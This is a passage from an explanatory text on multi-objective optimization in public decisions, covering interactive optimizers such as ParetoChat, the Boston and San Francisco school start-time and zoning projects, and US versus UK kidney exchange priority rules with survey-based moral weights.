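Interactive methods let people explore a frontier without looking at all of it. In the reference-point method, a person states the results they would like, and the optimizer looks for the plan whose worst shortfall is smallest. Suppose a doctor hopes to treat seven patients, two of them hard to treat. No plan achieves this, but (6,1) misses each target by one. Every other plan on the frontier misses one of the targets by at least two, so the optimizer returns (6,1). The method can find the compromises that weights miss, but someone still has to judge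 how a shortfall on one aim compares with a shortfall on another.

Other methods take different input from the person. In NIMBUS, the person sees a plan and says which aims should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse. NAUTILUS starts from a deliberately poor plan and improves it step by step, so the person does not have to start by giving something up.

In Ceyhan's ParetoChat, a language model turns a user's request, such as "a solution between 2 and 3", into weights or limits for the optimizer. Ceyhan tried it at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway on a past problem with 349 orders and 284 couriers. A balanced plan had 166 minutes of total delivery delay and 340 minutes of travel to pick-ups. Reducing the delay to 144 minutes raised the travel to 381, while reducing the travel to 286 raised the delay to 368.

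The model can translate a request into the wrong settings. In a second city, the user asked three times for the lowest possible delivery delay, and each time the model only gave delay a large weight. When the user told it to put delay strictly first, the new plan had the same delivery delay and travel time as the previous one but more pick-up delay, so it was dominated. Ceyhan concludes that the system must show users the settings it has chosen so that users can correct them.

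In a larger test, another AI model played the decision-maker, with preferences that ParetoChat could not see. On problems with three aims, it looked at about six plans per session with ParetoChat, compared with 18 using the reference-point method. It found the best plan in one of 30 sessions with ParetoChat, compared with seven using the other method. When told to continue for at least 15 rounds, it found the best plan in nine. Unlike an AI model, people often get tired or bored. Ceyhan cites earlier research with human subjects, which found that they often stop after a few rounds and that their choice may depend on where they started.

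Studies with people tend to be small. *Introducing Interactions in Multi-Objective Optimization of Software Architectures* (2023) had 14 participants, mostly academics, who guided a search for a software design over up to three rounds. The study examined whether they found the process useful, so it does not show whether they would have chosen differently from another starting point.

### Objections

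A frontier reflects only the aims that somebody measured. The plan (5,1) is dominated, but it leaves an hour free, and a nurse who expects an emergency might prefer it to (6,1). Adding free time as an aim would put (5,1) on the frontier, along with every other pair of totals. Keeping the short list and letting people propose other plans is more practical. The analyst can then tell the nurse that keeping the hour free means one fewer ordinary patient gets a place, and she can say whether the hour is worth that.

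The choice of axes also affects which plans the committee sees. If the clinic's chart shows hours of treatment instead of patients treated, the committee sees two plans instead of four. The compromises, (6,1) and (5,2), are left off because they provide the same seven hours as (4,3) but include fewer hard-to-treat patients.

Fairness, too, can be measured in several ways. The liver tool measures it by how sick patients are when they get a transplant. Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan (2022), in *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation*, instead use the ratio of available livers to patients who need one, and try to raise the lowest ratio at any transplant centre. With a fixed circle of 500 nautical miles, the ratios ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. Letting the circles differ in size narrowed the range to between 0.55 and 0.60. The tool's measures do not include this ratio, so its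 users could not have seen the improvement.

No set of axes is neutral, but a committee can ask to see the same plans plotted on several sets and check whether it still prefers the same plan. It can also ask the people affected which measures they want before the analyst plots anything. Both are much easier with a frontier than with a single recommended plan, which does not show the measures used to produce it.

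Finally, a frontier doesn't show who should choose from it. Ceyhan acknowledges that ParetoChat has no way of handling a group that disagrees. A frontier lets the group argue about four plans instead of a formula, and with two aims the plans form a line from one extreme to the other. If each member has a favourite and likes plans less the further they are from it along that line, the middle member's favourite beats every other plan in a majority vote. With three or more aims there is usually no such line. One majority may then prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. None of this settles who gets a vote. If the clinic's managers choose alone, Rosa and the ordinary patients who would lose their appointments have no say.

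## School start times and zones in Boston and San Francisco

Boston and San Francisco used an optimizer to work out new school start times and let officials choose between schedules. Boston's school committee approved a schedule in December 2017, but the district shelved it two weeks later. San Francisco adopted one in 2021 and was still using its three start times in 2025–26. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who worked on both projects, attribute San Francisco's success partly to a tool that let officials explore schedules themselves.

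### Why start times and bus routes belong together

Suppose nine schools each need ten bus trips every morning. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 90 buses. If three start at 7:30, three at 8:30 and three at 9:30, one bus can serve a school in each group, and 30 buses may be enough. But a bus that drops pupils at a 7:30 school can serve an 8:30 school only if it can reach the first stop of its next trip and complete that trip within the hour. The cheapest start time for a school therefore depends on where its pupils live and when other schools start.

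A district that draws its bus routes by hand can't easily tell what a new schedule would cost, so it tends to keep the old one. Most of Boston's start times dated from 1990. By 2017, more than 74% of its high-school students started before 8:00, although most teenagers can't fall asleep early and paediatricians recommend starting at 8:30 or later.

### Boston's bus routes

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the routing program they built for Boston, called BiRD. It works in five steps:

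1. Assign pupils to stops within walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
2. Join each school's stops into bus trips.
3. Repeat step 2 with different priorities, so that each school has several possible sets of routes, some needing fewer buses and others giving shorter rides.
4. Choose one set for each school so that the whole district can reuse its buses as much as possible.
5. Draw up an itinerary for each bus.

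The fourth step matters because the routes that use the fewest buses for one school may take too long for those buses to reach another school in time. In the researchers' tests, the program's results improved by 20% when it could choose between two sets of routes per school instead of having only one.

Boston's hand-drawn routes needed 650 buses, and BiRD found a solution with 530. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year, to make the transition smoother, and saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

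### Boston's start-time plan

Changing the start times as well promised larger savings. Routing the whole city again for every possible schedule would have taken too long, so the researchers used an approximation. For each pair of schools and each pair of start times, they calculated a cost c that is low when the same buses can easily serve both schools. A second cost, a, measures how undesirable a start time is for one school, for example because it makes teenagers start too early. If x(S,t) is 1 when school S starts at time t and 0 otherwise, the problem is:

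minimize Σ a(S,t) × x(S,t) + Σ c(S,t,S′,t′) × x(S,t) × x(S′,t′)

subject to each school having exactly one start time.

The program picks a few schools at random, finds their best times while holding all the others fixed, and repeats this until nothing improves. This works well in practice but doesn't guarantee that the schedule is the best possible, or even close to it. If the program moves one school at a time, for example, it stops when no single move helps, even if moving two schools together would. The district chose a scenario labelled "Optimal", which was the best schedule the program had found for one set of weights.

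The aims came from a public consultation that the district began in 2016. Bertsimas and colleagues list four: more high-school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, and transport savings to reinvest in classrooms. The district also wanted to pursue all four equitably. The weights were meant to reflect policymakers' priorities, and the researchers explored tens of thousands of tradeoffs. One curve plotted families' and staff's satisfaction with start times, measured by a survey, against the number of buses. Each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district had never been able to quantify such a tradeoff before.

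The chosen plan did very well on the stated aims. Only 6% of high-school students would have started before 8:00, down from 74%, and 15% of elementary pupils would have finished after 4:00, down from 33%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* puts the further savings at $12 million a year. But the plan would have changed start times at 85% of schools, with a median change of one hour.

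The four aims did not include avoiding early starts for young children or large changes to a family's day. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports that more than 80 people signed up to complain at a school committee meeting. One parent objected that officials "asked us what we wanted" and then did what they themselves wanted, without thinking of young children at the bus stop at 6:30 a.m. A single mother of five asked who would pay for after-school care if school ended earlier. Surveys had shown that most parents preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30.

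The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan on grounds of cost and racial fairness. Under the old schedule, 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. The plan would have closed this gap by raising the share to just under half in every group. Chang and committee members acknowledged that little research existed on how such early starts affect young children's education.

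In their 2019 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that the district had delayed the plan because it changed so much and some families had protested. The delay, they said, would give the district time to adjust the weights and constraints. They called the families' concerns legitimate and said the model could include them as further aims. They also had reasons to doubt that the protests represented the whole city. Parents disagreed about the best start time even within one school, and schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates to the district's survey. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods already tended to start later, so some of the families with most to lose were well off.

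The paper expressed the hope that leaders could decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community". But people had discussed general aims before they saw how those aims would affect their own school's timetable. Someone who sincerely wants teenagers to sleep longer can still object to a 7:15 start for a six-year-old.

*Bus Routing Optimization* later attributed the failure to strong opposition from school communities that the changes would have hurt. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) attribute the failure to stakeholders feeling excluded from the process.

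### San Francisco's start times

In December 2020, the San Francisco Unified School District's chief of operations asked Delarue for help. A new California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 a.m. and middle grades no earlier than 8:00 a.m., and the district had to comply by July 2022. Before the pandemic, its schools had started at 19 different times.

*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how officials and researchers depend on each other. Officials can't calculate a schedule themselves, so they rely on researchers, who don't know which changes would cause trouble until officials tell them. If every new request has to go to the researchers and come back as a schedule, both sides spend much of their time waiting. The model suggests that making the two sides less dependent on each other helps more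 than making either of them faster.

They therefore built a tool that officials could use on their own. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, a simpler estimate of transport costs cut the time needed to produce a schedule from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. The researchers aimed for schedules that were "good enough" for the bus budget and narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand. Officials then worked with these in a Google spreadsheet:

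1. They ticked boxes for the constraints they wanted.
2. The tool produced the best schedules that met those constraints.
3. They compared the effects on transport costs, community preferences and existing routines.
4. They could then change the boxes and try again, without waiting for the researchers.

The researchers found that this helped officials identify their priorities and constraints far more efficiently, though they were judging their own project. By April 2021 the district had a schedule for all 133 schools, with start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools now finish at the same time so that their teachers can train together, an aim that a formula for bus costs would not have included.

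The researchers estimated the savings at nearly $5.5 million a year. SFUSD's own estimate, in its announcement of the new schedules (2021), was about $3 million.

In spring 2022, the district surveyed families and staff at elementary and K-8 (kindergarten to eighth grade) schools. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that the survey covered nearly 28,000 people and that a majority approved of the changes. The survey left out high schools, whose students the law was meant to help. It also came after the change, so it can't show whether people were happier than before.

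Patel's *Surprise?* (2023), a student project, analysed 6,304 responses, most of them from parents. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it depended heavily on which start time people got:

| Start time received | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

African American respondents averaged 2.98, white respondents 3.24 and Asian respondents 3.41. Response rates ranged from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others. Reweighting the answers to match the district's population barely changed the average, but it can't correct for dissatisfied people being more or less likely than others to reply.

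### Drawing school zones

San Francisco also tried to design school zones by repeated exchange. Its school board wanted elementary schools that were more diverse, closer to home and easier for families to predict. In December 2020, after 11 committee meetings and 12 community workshops, the board approved a policy under which families would choose among several schools in their own zone, with the zone boundaries to be decided later.

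In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo used an optimizer to draw possible zone maps. It assigns each small area of the city to one zone and keeps zones compact by minimizing the number of neighbouring pairs of areas split between zones. Constraints limit how far zones may differ in their number of schools, shortage of seats, family income and racial make-up. With about 6,000 census blocks, the problem was too large to solve directly, so the researchers first solved it for 59 larger areas and then used that map as a starting point for finer maps.

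Stakeholders had to revise their demands because the ideal ones contradicted each other. Requiring exactly the same racial balance in every zone left no possible map. Stakeholders could not say in advance how much imbalance they would accept, because that depended on what they would have to give up elsewhere. So the researchers generated maps, showed what each one achieved, and let stakeholders tighten, loosen or replace constraints before the next round. They also built an interactive tool that uses language models to help connect stakeholders' requests to the program that draws the maps.

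The exchange led the researchers to change the model. At first the objective combined compactness with several measures of balance, but stakeholders could not tell how much each measure counted or why the program had suggested a particular map. The researchers then kept only compactness in the objective and turned the other measures into limits that people could adjust. The clinic's staff might also find a limit such as "at least one hard-to-treat patient a day" easier to discuss than a weight such as w = 1.5.

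Most people could not change some of the choices that shaped the maps. Each zone had to grow outwards from a chosen starting point, and the rule that kept zones in one piece also excluded some valid maps. The researchers tried 90 sets of starting points, which they chose with district staff, who also helped settle the constraints for the published maps. A resident who adjusted only the limits would therefore have been exploring options that others had already narrowed.

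In simulations of families' choices, only the plans with six or seven large zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved pupils in them. But a plan with 18 small zones placed many more pupils within half a mile of their school.

None of these maps took effect. In October 2022, the district postponed the policy to 2026–27, explaining in *Extending Student Assignment Policy Timeline by One Year to 2026-27* that zone maps depend on predictable school capacities. It dropped that date in April 2025. On 13 October 2026, the board voted 5–2 to develop a system that guarantees each family a place at a school near home and sharply limits choice. The final vote is due in April 2027. Roth (2026) notes in *School choice in San Francisco* that the decision nearly coincided with the publication of the researchers' long study of the city's options. The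 study found that no policy was better than another on every aim.

The vote also went against the district's survey. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that 72% of nearly 3,000 respondents said an alternative with more choice would meet their needs, compared with 48% for the plan the board chose. Supporters on the board argued that citywide choice favours families with the time to navigate it. Some parents feared that limiting choice would hurt poorer families in the city's southeast. Better maps could inform this disagreement, but the board still had to decide which unfairness mattered more.

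### Did repeated exchange make the difference?

It is tempting to conclude that Boston failed because it presented a finished plan and San Francisco succeeded because officials explored their options first. But the two cities' start-time plans differed in many other ways:

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new start time | 85% | 62% (79 of the 127 in the district's breakdown) |
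| Median change | 1 hour | 15 to 30 minutes (40 to 50 among schools that changed) |
| Earliest start for elementary pupils | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| State law requiring later starts | No | Yes |
| Schools during planning | Open as usual | Disrupted by the pandemic |

The smaller changes alone could explain much of the calmer reception in San Francisco. The spreadsheet may be part of the reason the changes were smaller, because it showed officials how much disruption each schedule would cause. But San Francisco started from a different position, and nobody knows how small a change Boston's officials would have found with the same spreadsheet.

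The law also made a difference. Boston's committee had to defend giving teenagers the later starts at young children's expense, while San Francisco could not keep its old schedule unchanged because the state had already ruled out the 7:50 start for high schools and middle grades. Because of the pandemic, schools had also not used their old timetables for over a year.

Disruption from the pandemic did not guarantee that families would accept new start times, however. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Atlanta planned to start its high schools at 7:45 in autumn 2021, but the superintendent moved the start to 8:45 after protests. Some critics said the district should have asked for public input earlier. In Denver, families complained that they learned of new start times two months after the first round of school choice, according to Chalkbeat's *Denver is standardizing school start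 times to improve bus service*. These cases make the pandemic a weaker explanation for acceptance, but they don't show that an interactive tool would have prevented the complaints.

It is also unclear how much San Francisco's families took part. Drossman and colleagues say that parents and principals used the interactive tools, whereas INFORMS describes district leaders exploring the schedules. If mostly officials used the tools, they may have helped the district anticipate objections without giving families much say. Patel's figures are consistent with people simply liking the schedule when they got the time they wanted.

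The only controlled comparison uses simulated people. Drossman and colleagues built a smaller version of San Francisco's problem, with ten schools and three start times, giving 59,049 possible schedules. Language models played parents, principals and other stakeholders, each with hidden preferences, and discussed schedules with an AI agent that could run an optimizer. Conversations led to the stakeholder's best schedule 65% of the time. A single exchange did so 17% of the time, even when the stakeholder tried to explain everything at the start.

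This is good evidence that repeated exchanges help a program find out what one person wants. It does not show how to settle a conflict between people, because each simulated stakeholder had only their own preferences to satisfy. Boston's parents and San Francisco's school board faced that harder problem, since giving one family a better start time or school place could leave another with a worse one.

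A district could learn more with little effort by asking officials and families to write down their aims before they see any schedule, then recording what they change after each round and why. The tool is mainly a faster way to find a schedule if their aims barely change, but if the aims change a lot, the district should be wary of any plan based on aims that people agreed to before seeing the results.

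## Who sets the priorities in kidney exchange

Committees in the United States and the United Kingdom have each published rules for choosing between patients when a kidney exchange cannot include everyone. The two sets of rules can lead to different choices from the same group of patients. Researchers have also tried taking such priorities from public surveys, but later studies found that people often change their answers from one day to the next.

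### Cycles, chains and the integer program

Around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help, as Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025) report in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*. In a kidney exchange, patients with incompatible donors swap donors. In a cycle, each donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first patient. A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who asks for no kidney in return. It ends when the last donor gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list or agrees to start another chain later.

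Many programmes limit cycles to two or three pairs. Surgeons try to perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because a donor whose own patient already has a kidney could back out, and in most countries no contract can prevent this. One illness or failed compatibility test can stop a cycle. In the UK, about 69% of the transplants selected between 2019 and 2023 went ahead. Chains can be longer because each patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one.

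Computers can quickly find the largest possible number of transplants if cycles are limited to two pairs or have no length limit. If the limit is three or more pairs, the problem is NP-hard.

Programmes usually solve it as an integer program. Let x(c) be 1 if the programme carries out cycle or chain c and 0 otherwise, and let w(c) be the total weight of its transplants. The problem is:

maximize Σ w(c) × x(c)

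subject to Σ x(c) ≤ 1 for each pair and each altruistic donor, where this sum covers only the cycles and chains that include them.

The constraint stops anyone from taking part twice. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the optimizer finds the plan with the most transplants.

This four-pair example comes from Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, with names added:

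| Patient | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | AB | O |
| Omar | O | A |
| Ivy | A | AB |
| Olga | O | AB |

Patients with type O blood can only receive a kidney from a type O donor, so Omar and Olga both need Dev's donor. In one plan, Dev's donor gives to Omar, Omar's donor gives to Ivy, and Ivy's donor gives to Dev. In the other, Dev and Olga swap donors. If all transplants have equal weight, the three-way swap ranks higher because it produces three transplants instead of two, and Olga doesn't get a kidney.

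### Points added together

The US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) assigns points to every possible transplant in its national pilot programme. An optimizer then picks the set of exchanges with the highest total. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) sets out the points that took effect on 24 October 2019.

Each transplant starts with 100 points. The patient's blood type adds up to 100 and the donor's up to 500, with the most points for the types that are hardest to match. Waiting adds 0.07 points a day. Patients who were under 18 when they registered get 100 points, and those who have donated an organ get 150. The largest ordinary bonus, up to 2,000 points, goes to sensitized patients, whose antibodies would react against many donors' kidneys.

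If nobody in the example is sensitized and all four joined on the same day, Dev's transplant is worth 100 points, Omar's 450, Ivy's 625 and Olga's 700. The three-way swap scores 1,175 points and the two-way swap 800, so the three-way swap is chosen. But if Olga would react to 98% of donors, though not to Dev's, her transplant is worth another 1,250 points. The two-way swap then scores 2,050, and the programme arranges two transplants instead of three.

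Adding points together determines how much each aim counts against every other, including aims that nobody compared. A patient who reacts to 95% of donors gets 200 points more than one who reacts to 94%, and it would take almost eight years of waiting to make up the difference. Reacting to every donor is worth as much as 78 years of waiting. The committee may have wanted these results, but nobody could find them by reading the points table one line at a time.

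Points can also work like a ranking if they are far enough apart. A patient whose donor has already given a kidney, but who never received one in return, gets 1,000,000 points, more than any realistic combination of other patients could total. But with a number that large, a solver that stops within 0.01% of the best total could miss a difference of 100 points between other patients.

Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in most exchanges as "often opaque and set in an ad-hoc fashion by a committee". The American points are at least public, and so is the process for changing them. OPTN's Kidney Transplantation Committee proposed the new points in 2015. OPTN's *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* (2015) justifies them as a way to give hard-to-match patients fairer access and to increase transplants overall. The public could comment that August, and the board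 approved the change in December, but it didn't take effect for almost four more years.

OPTN's executive committee amended the written policy on kidney exchange, which had left out a rule that the software applied. If a patient had several donors, the software counted only the donor whose blood type earned the fewest points. An outsider who checked the results against the published policy could have calculated the wrong total for these patients.

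Later revisions went through the same process. OPTN's *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy* (2022) records eight weeks of public comment, followed by board approval in December 2022 and a start date in February 2023. McMahon's (2023) briefing for the board, *Align OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Blood Type Matching Policy*, summarizes public comments and includes a plan for monitoring the change afterwards.

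### Objectives in ranked order

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs the UK's exchange four times a year. NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), in force since 10 April 2026, tells the optimizer to pursue five aims in order, keeping the best result on each before moving to the next:

1. Arrange as many two-way exchanges as possible, counting any three-way exchange that contains a two-way one to fall back on.
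2. Arrange as many transplants as possible.
3. Use as few three-way exchanges as possible.
4. Include as many fallback exchanges as possible in the three-way ones.
5. Achieve the highest total score.

The score gives a patient 50 points for each earlier matching run they took part in and up to 50 for sensitization. A good tissue match adds up to 15 points, and a small age difference between donors adds 3.

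In the example, the three-way swap has a fallback, because Dev and Omar could still swap donors if Ivy fell ill. The two plans therefore tie on the first aim, and the three-way swap does better on the second. Olga's sensitization makes no difference, and neither do the points she gets for each earlier run, since the optimizer compares scores only when plans tie on the first four aims.

The ranking can also lead the programme to arrange fewer transplants than it could. Suppose Dev has antibodies against Omar's donor, and Ivy has antibodies against Dev's donor. The three-way swap is still possible, since it requires neither of those transplants, but it no longer has a fallback. The two-way swap now ranks higher on the first aim, so the programme arranges two transplants instead of three.

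| Situation | Plan under the US points | Plan under the UK ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is sensitized | Dev, Omar and Ivy | Dev, Omar and Ivy |
| Olga would react to 98% of donors | Dev and Olga | Dev, Omar and Ivy |
| The three-way swap has no fallback | Dev, Omar and Ivy | Dev and Olga |

Nearly a third of selected transplants fall through, so it makes sense to prefer exchanges that can survive a failure. But a strict ranking of aims can't specify how much this benefit is worth. It favours one more exchange of the preferred kind even if that means one fewer transplant and the risk of failure is tiny. Spain's programme, which Barkel and colleagues describe, has similar aims but puts the number of transplants first.

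The UK score also weighs sensitization against waiting time. A patient who reacts to every donor gets the same number of points as an unsensitized patient with one earlier matching run, so full sensitization is worth three months of waiting in the UK, compared with 78 years in the American table. The difference is smaller in practice, because sensitized patients tend to go unmatched repeatedly and gain points each time.

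NHSBT's Kidney Advisory Group writes the policy, and a clinical governance group approves it and reviews it every year. In *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme*, Burnapp describes the criteria as "developed with transplant community". The policy's opening statement on approval does not mention a public comment stage like the American one.

Some of the most important choices are outside the five aims. The University of Glasgow's *Algorithms for paired kidney donation* reports that the scheme added three-way exchanges in 2008, short chains in 2012 and longer ones in 2015. In 2018, NHSBT made chains the default for altruistic donors. Under the 2026 policy, the highest-priority patients on the national waiting list have priority for altruistic donors' kidneys before the January and July runs, but not before the April and October runs. The month a donor comes forward can therefore determine whether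 the kidney goes to one of these patients or starts a chain.

If an error by NHSBT leaves someone out of a run, the policy lets NHSBT cancel the results and run the program again. A patient who loses an offered transplant as a result can get priority on the national waiting list. If a hospital made the error, the original results stand, and the patient who was left out gets no priority.

### What it costs to favour sensitized patients

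Highly sensitized patients wait about three times as long as others. Giving them priority can reduce the total number of transplants, and researchers measure this loss as the "price of fairness". In the four-pair example, choosing Olga reduces the number of transplants from three to two.

Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm applied this measure to kidney exchange in 2014. They studied two rules that resemble the British and American approaches. One puts highly sensitized patients first and then does the best it can for everyone else, while the other gives extra weight to transplants for highly sensitized patients. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) reports that they put the price of fairness at no more than 2/33, or about 6%, as the pool becomes very large. Its own estimate for large pools is typically below 1%.

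Chains further reduce the efficiency loss from fairness rules. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) extends the 2014 result to pools with altruistic donors, and finds that the loss falls towards zero when there are many of them. These results apply to large random pools. In the worst case, the loss under either rule can be arbitrarily high, as McElfresh (2021) shows in *Practical Algorithms for Resource Allocation and Decision Making*. A programme can set a maximum loss in advance, and McElfresh provides algorithms that respect it.

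Evidence from national programmes also suggests that the loss of transplants can be small, although it concerns somewhat different aims. Barkel and colleagues describe a Dutch study which found that putting patients' expected years of healthy life ahead of the number of transplants would reduce transplants by at most one a year and bring a significant gain in healthy life. In a Canadian study, the optimizer held back donors who were likely to be more useful in a later run. Compared with maximizing each run separately, this increased the number of transplants, shortened the average wait and improved the researchers' measure of fairness. A loss that looks unavoidable in one run may therefore disappear over several years.

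Such simulations depend heavily on their assumptions, as Barkel and colleagues warn. Two teams that studied whether to let chains continue from one run to the next reached opposite conclusions, probably because they set up their experiments differently.

A count of transplants also doesn't show which patients a rule harms, because a rule could keep the number of transplants the same and still let more people die waiting. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) looks at patients who can't wait long and finds a theoretical advantage in putting them ahead of highly sensitized patients.

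### Priorities taken from the public

Freedman and colleagues wanted to replace the committee's weights with weights estimated from other people's moral judgements. They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient a kidney policy should and should not take into account. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Age had 80 mentions, but the question had used it as an example.

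The researchers then gave each of these three attributes two possible values, which produced eight patient profiles. They showed 289 other people all 28 possible pairs of profiles, and for each pair participants had to choose which patient should get the only available kidney.

To turn the answers into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. If profiles i and j have scores p(i) and p(j), the probability that a person chooses i is:

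p(i) ÷ (p(i) + p(j))

The scores that best fitted the 8,092 answers were:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
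| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model predicts that a person would choose the first profile over the second 81% of the time, since 1 ÷ 1.236 is 0.81. This doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. No one had compared saving one patient with saving two, either, so the researchers used the scores only to choose among plans that tied for the most transplants. In the four-pair example, Olga would lose out whatever her profile.

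Using the scores to break ties made a large difference to which patients were matched. In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Every profile had roughly the same chance without the scores, but when they were used, patients with the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one.

Almost all of this effect was on pairs in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Everyone in the example except Dev is in such a pair. Other pairs are easy enough to match that their scores hardly mattered.

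The results also barely changed when the researchers replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the profiles in the same order. A committee that uses scores only in this way can concentrate on how it ranks the profiles.

### People who change their answers or decline to choose

A survey that asks each question once can't show whether people would give the same answer later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated six kidney comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost never changed their minds about easy cases, but on controversial ones they departed from their own usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent throughout.

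The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found much the same among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed 6% to 20% of their answers to repeated questions, depending on the question. Models trained on the least stable participants' answers made more errors, and in most tests their errors increased over time.

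Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or perhaps because they were tired. A programme should respect the first kind of change and ignore the second, but it can't distinguish them from the choices alone. Interviews can help. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their opinion on whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

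Random changes in people's answers are a smaller problem for Freedman's ranking than these figures might suggest. If everyone had a 15% chance of giving the opposite answer on a given day, a 94% majority would shrink to about 81% and a 60% majority to 57%, but neither would reverse. Results are less reliable when opinion is closely divided. In one of Boerstler's comparisons, participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, and their individual answers varied too much to treat that as a clear preference.

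Forcing people to choose between patients may distort the results. In the first experiment in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 60 people answered 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, and another 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin 30% of the time. The more popular patient got 83% of the votes in the first group. In the second group, that share was 89% if coin flips were left out and 77% if each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Neither method matched the forced-choice result, so coin flips can't simply be discarded or treated as ties.

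The researchers give an example of how a forced choice can hide a preference for leaving the decision to chance. If two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four, people who must choose overwhelmingly pick the one who drinks less, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A survey without the coin-flip option would make one extra drink a week look like a reason to deny someone a kidney.

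These later studies continue Freedman's work more than they criticize it, since Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer co-wrote all four survey papers. Freedman and colleagues had already called their method a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey can be enough when the answer is clear, but that policies on who gets a kidney should not be based on studies that never repeat a question. Keswani and colleagues would also ask people for their reasons, and might show them where their answers conflict.

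All of these participants judged invented patients and had nothing at stake. Doctors or people waiting for a kidney might answer differently and be more or less consistent.

### Whether a majority should decide

The case for asking the public is strongest for ties. A programme has to break them somehow, and a public preference is at least a stated reason, unlike a solver's default choice. Committee members have no special expertise in whether a patient's children should count. Using public preferences only to break ties also doesn't reduce the number of transplants in any single run.

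A majority vote gives unpopular patients little protection. In Freedman's study, the researchers considered only attributes that more people wanted to include than exclude. Race stayed out of the patient profiles because most participants objected to it, and nothing else in the method would have excluded it. Criminal record had nine mentions in favor and four against, and was left out only because few people mentioned it.

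The burden also falls unevenly. The public's disapproval would hardly affect a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type, but one with type O blood could miss out on a kidney because of it. If drinking is a good reason to put someone last, it is hard to see why it should count mainly against people who were already hard to match. A lottery among the tied plans would avoid judging patients, and the many participants who chose to flip a coin might prefer that.

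A patient who loses her place should also be able to challenge the reason. If the reason is that sensitized patients have fewer other chances of a match, she can dispute it and doctors can check it, but she has little basis for contesting a survey finding that most people preferred someone younger. Public surveys are therefore more useful for showing a committee which factors people care about than for setting the final order. The committee should still have to defend its choice to patients and donors, and some factors should be off limits however popular they are.

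The surveys also did not cover the choice on which the American and British rules differ. Respondents chose who should get a single kidney, but they never had to decide whether a transplant for Olga, who may never get another chance, is worth more than transplants for both Omar and Ivy.

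## Scoring rules for donated lungs in the United States

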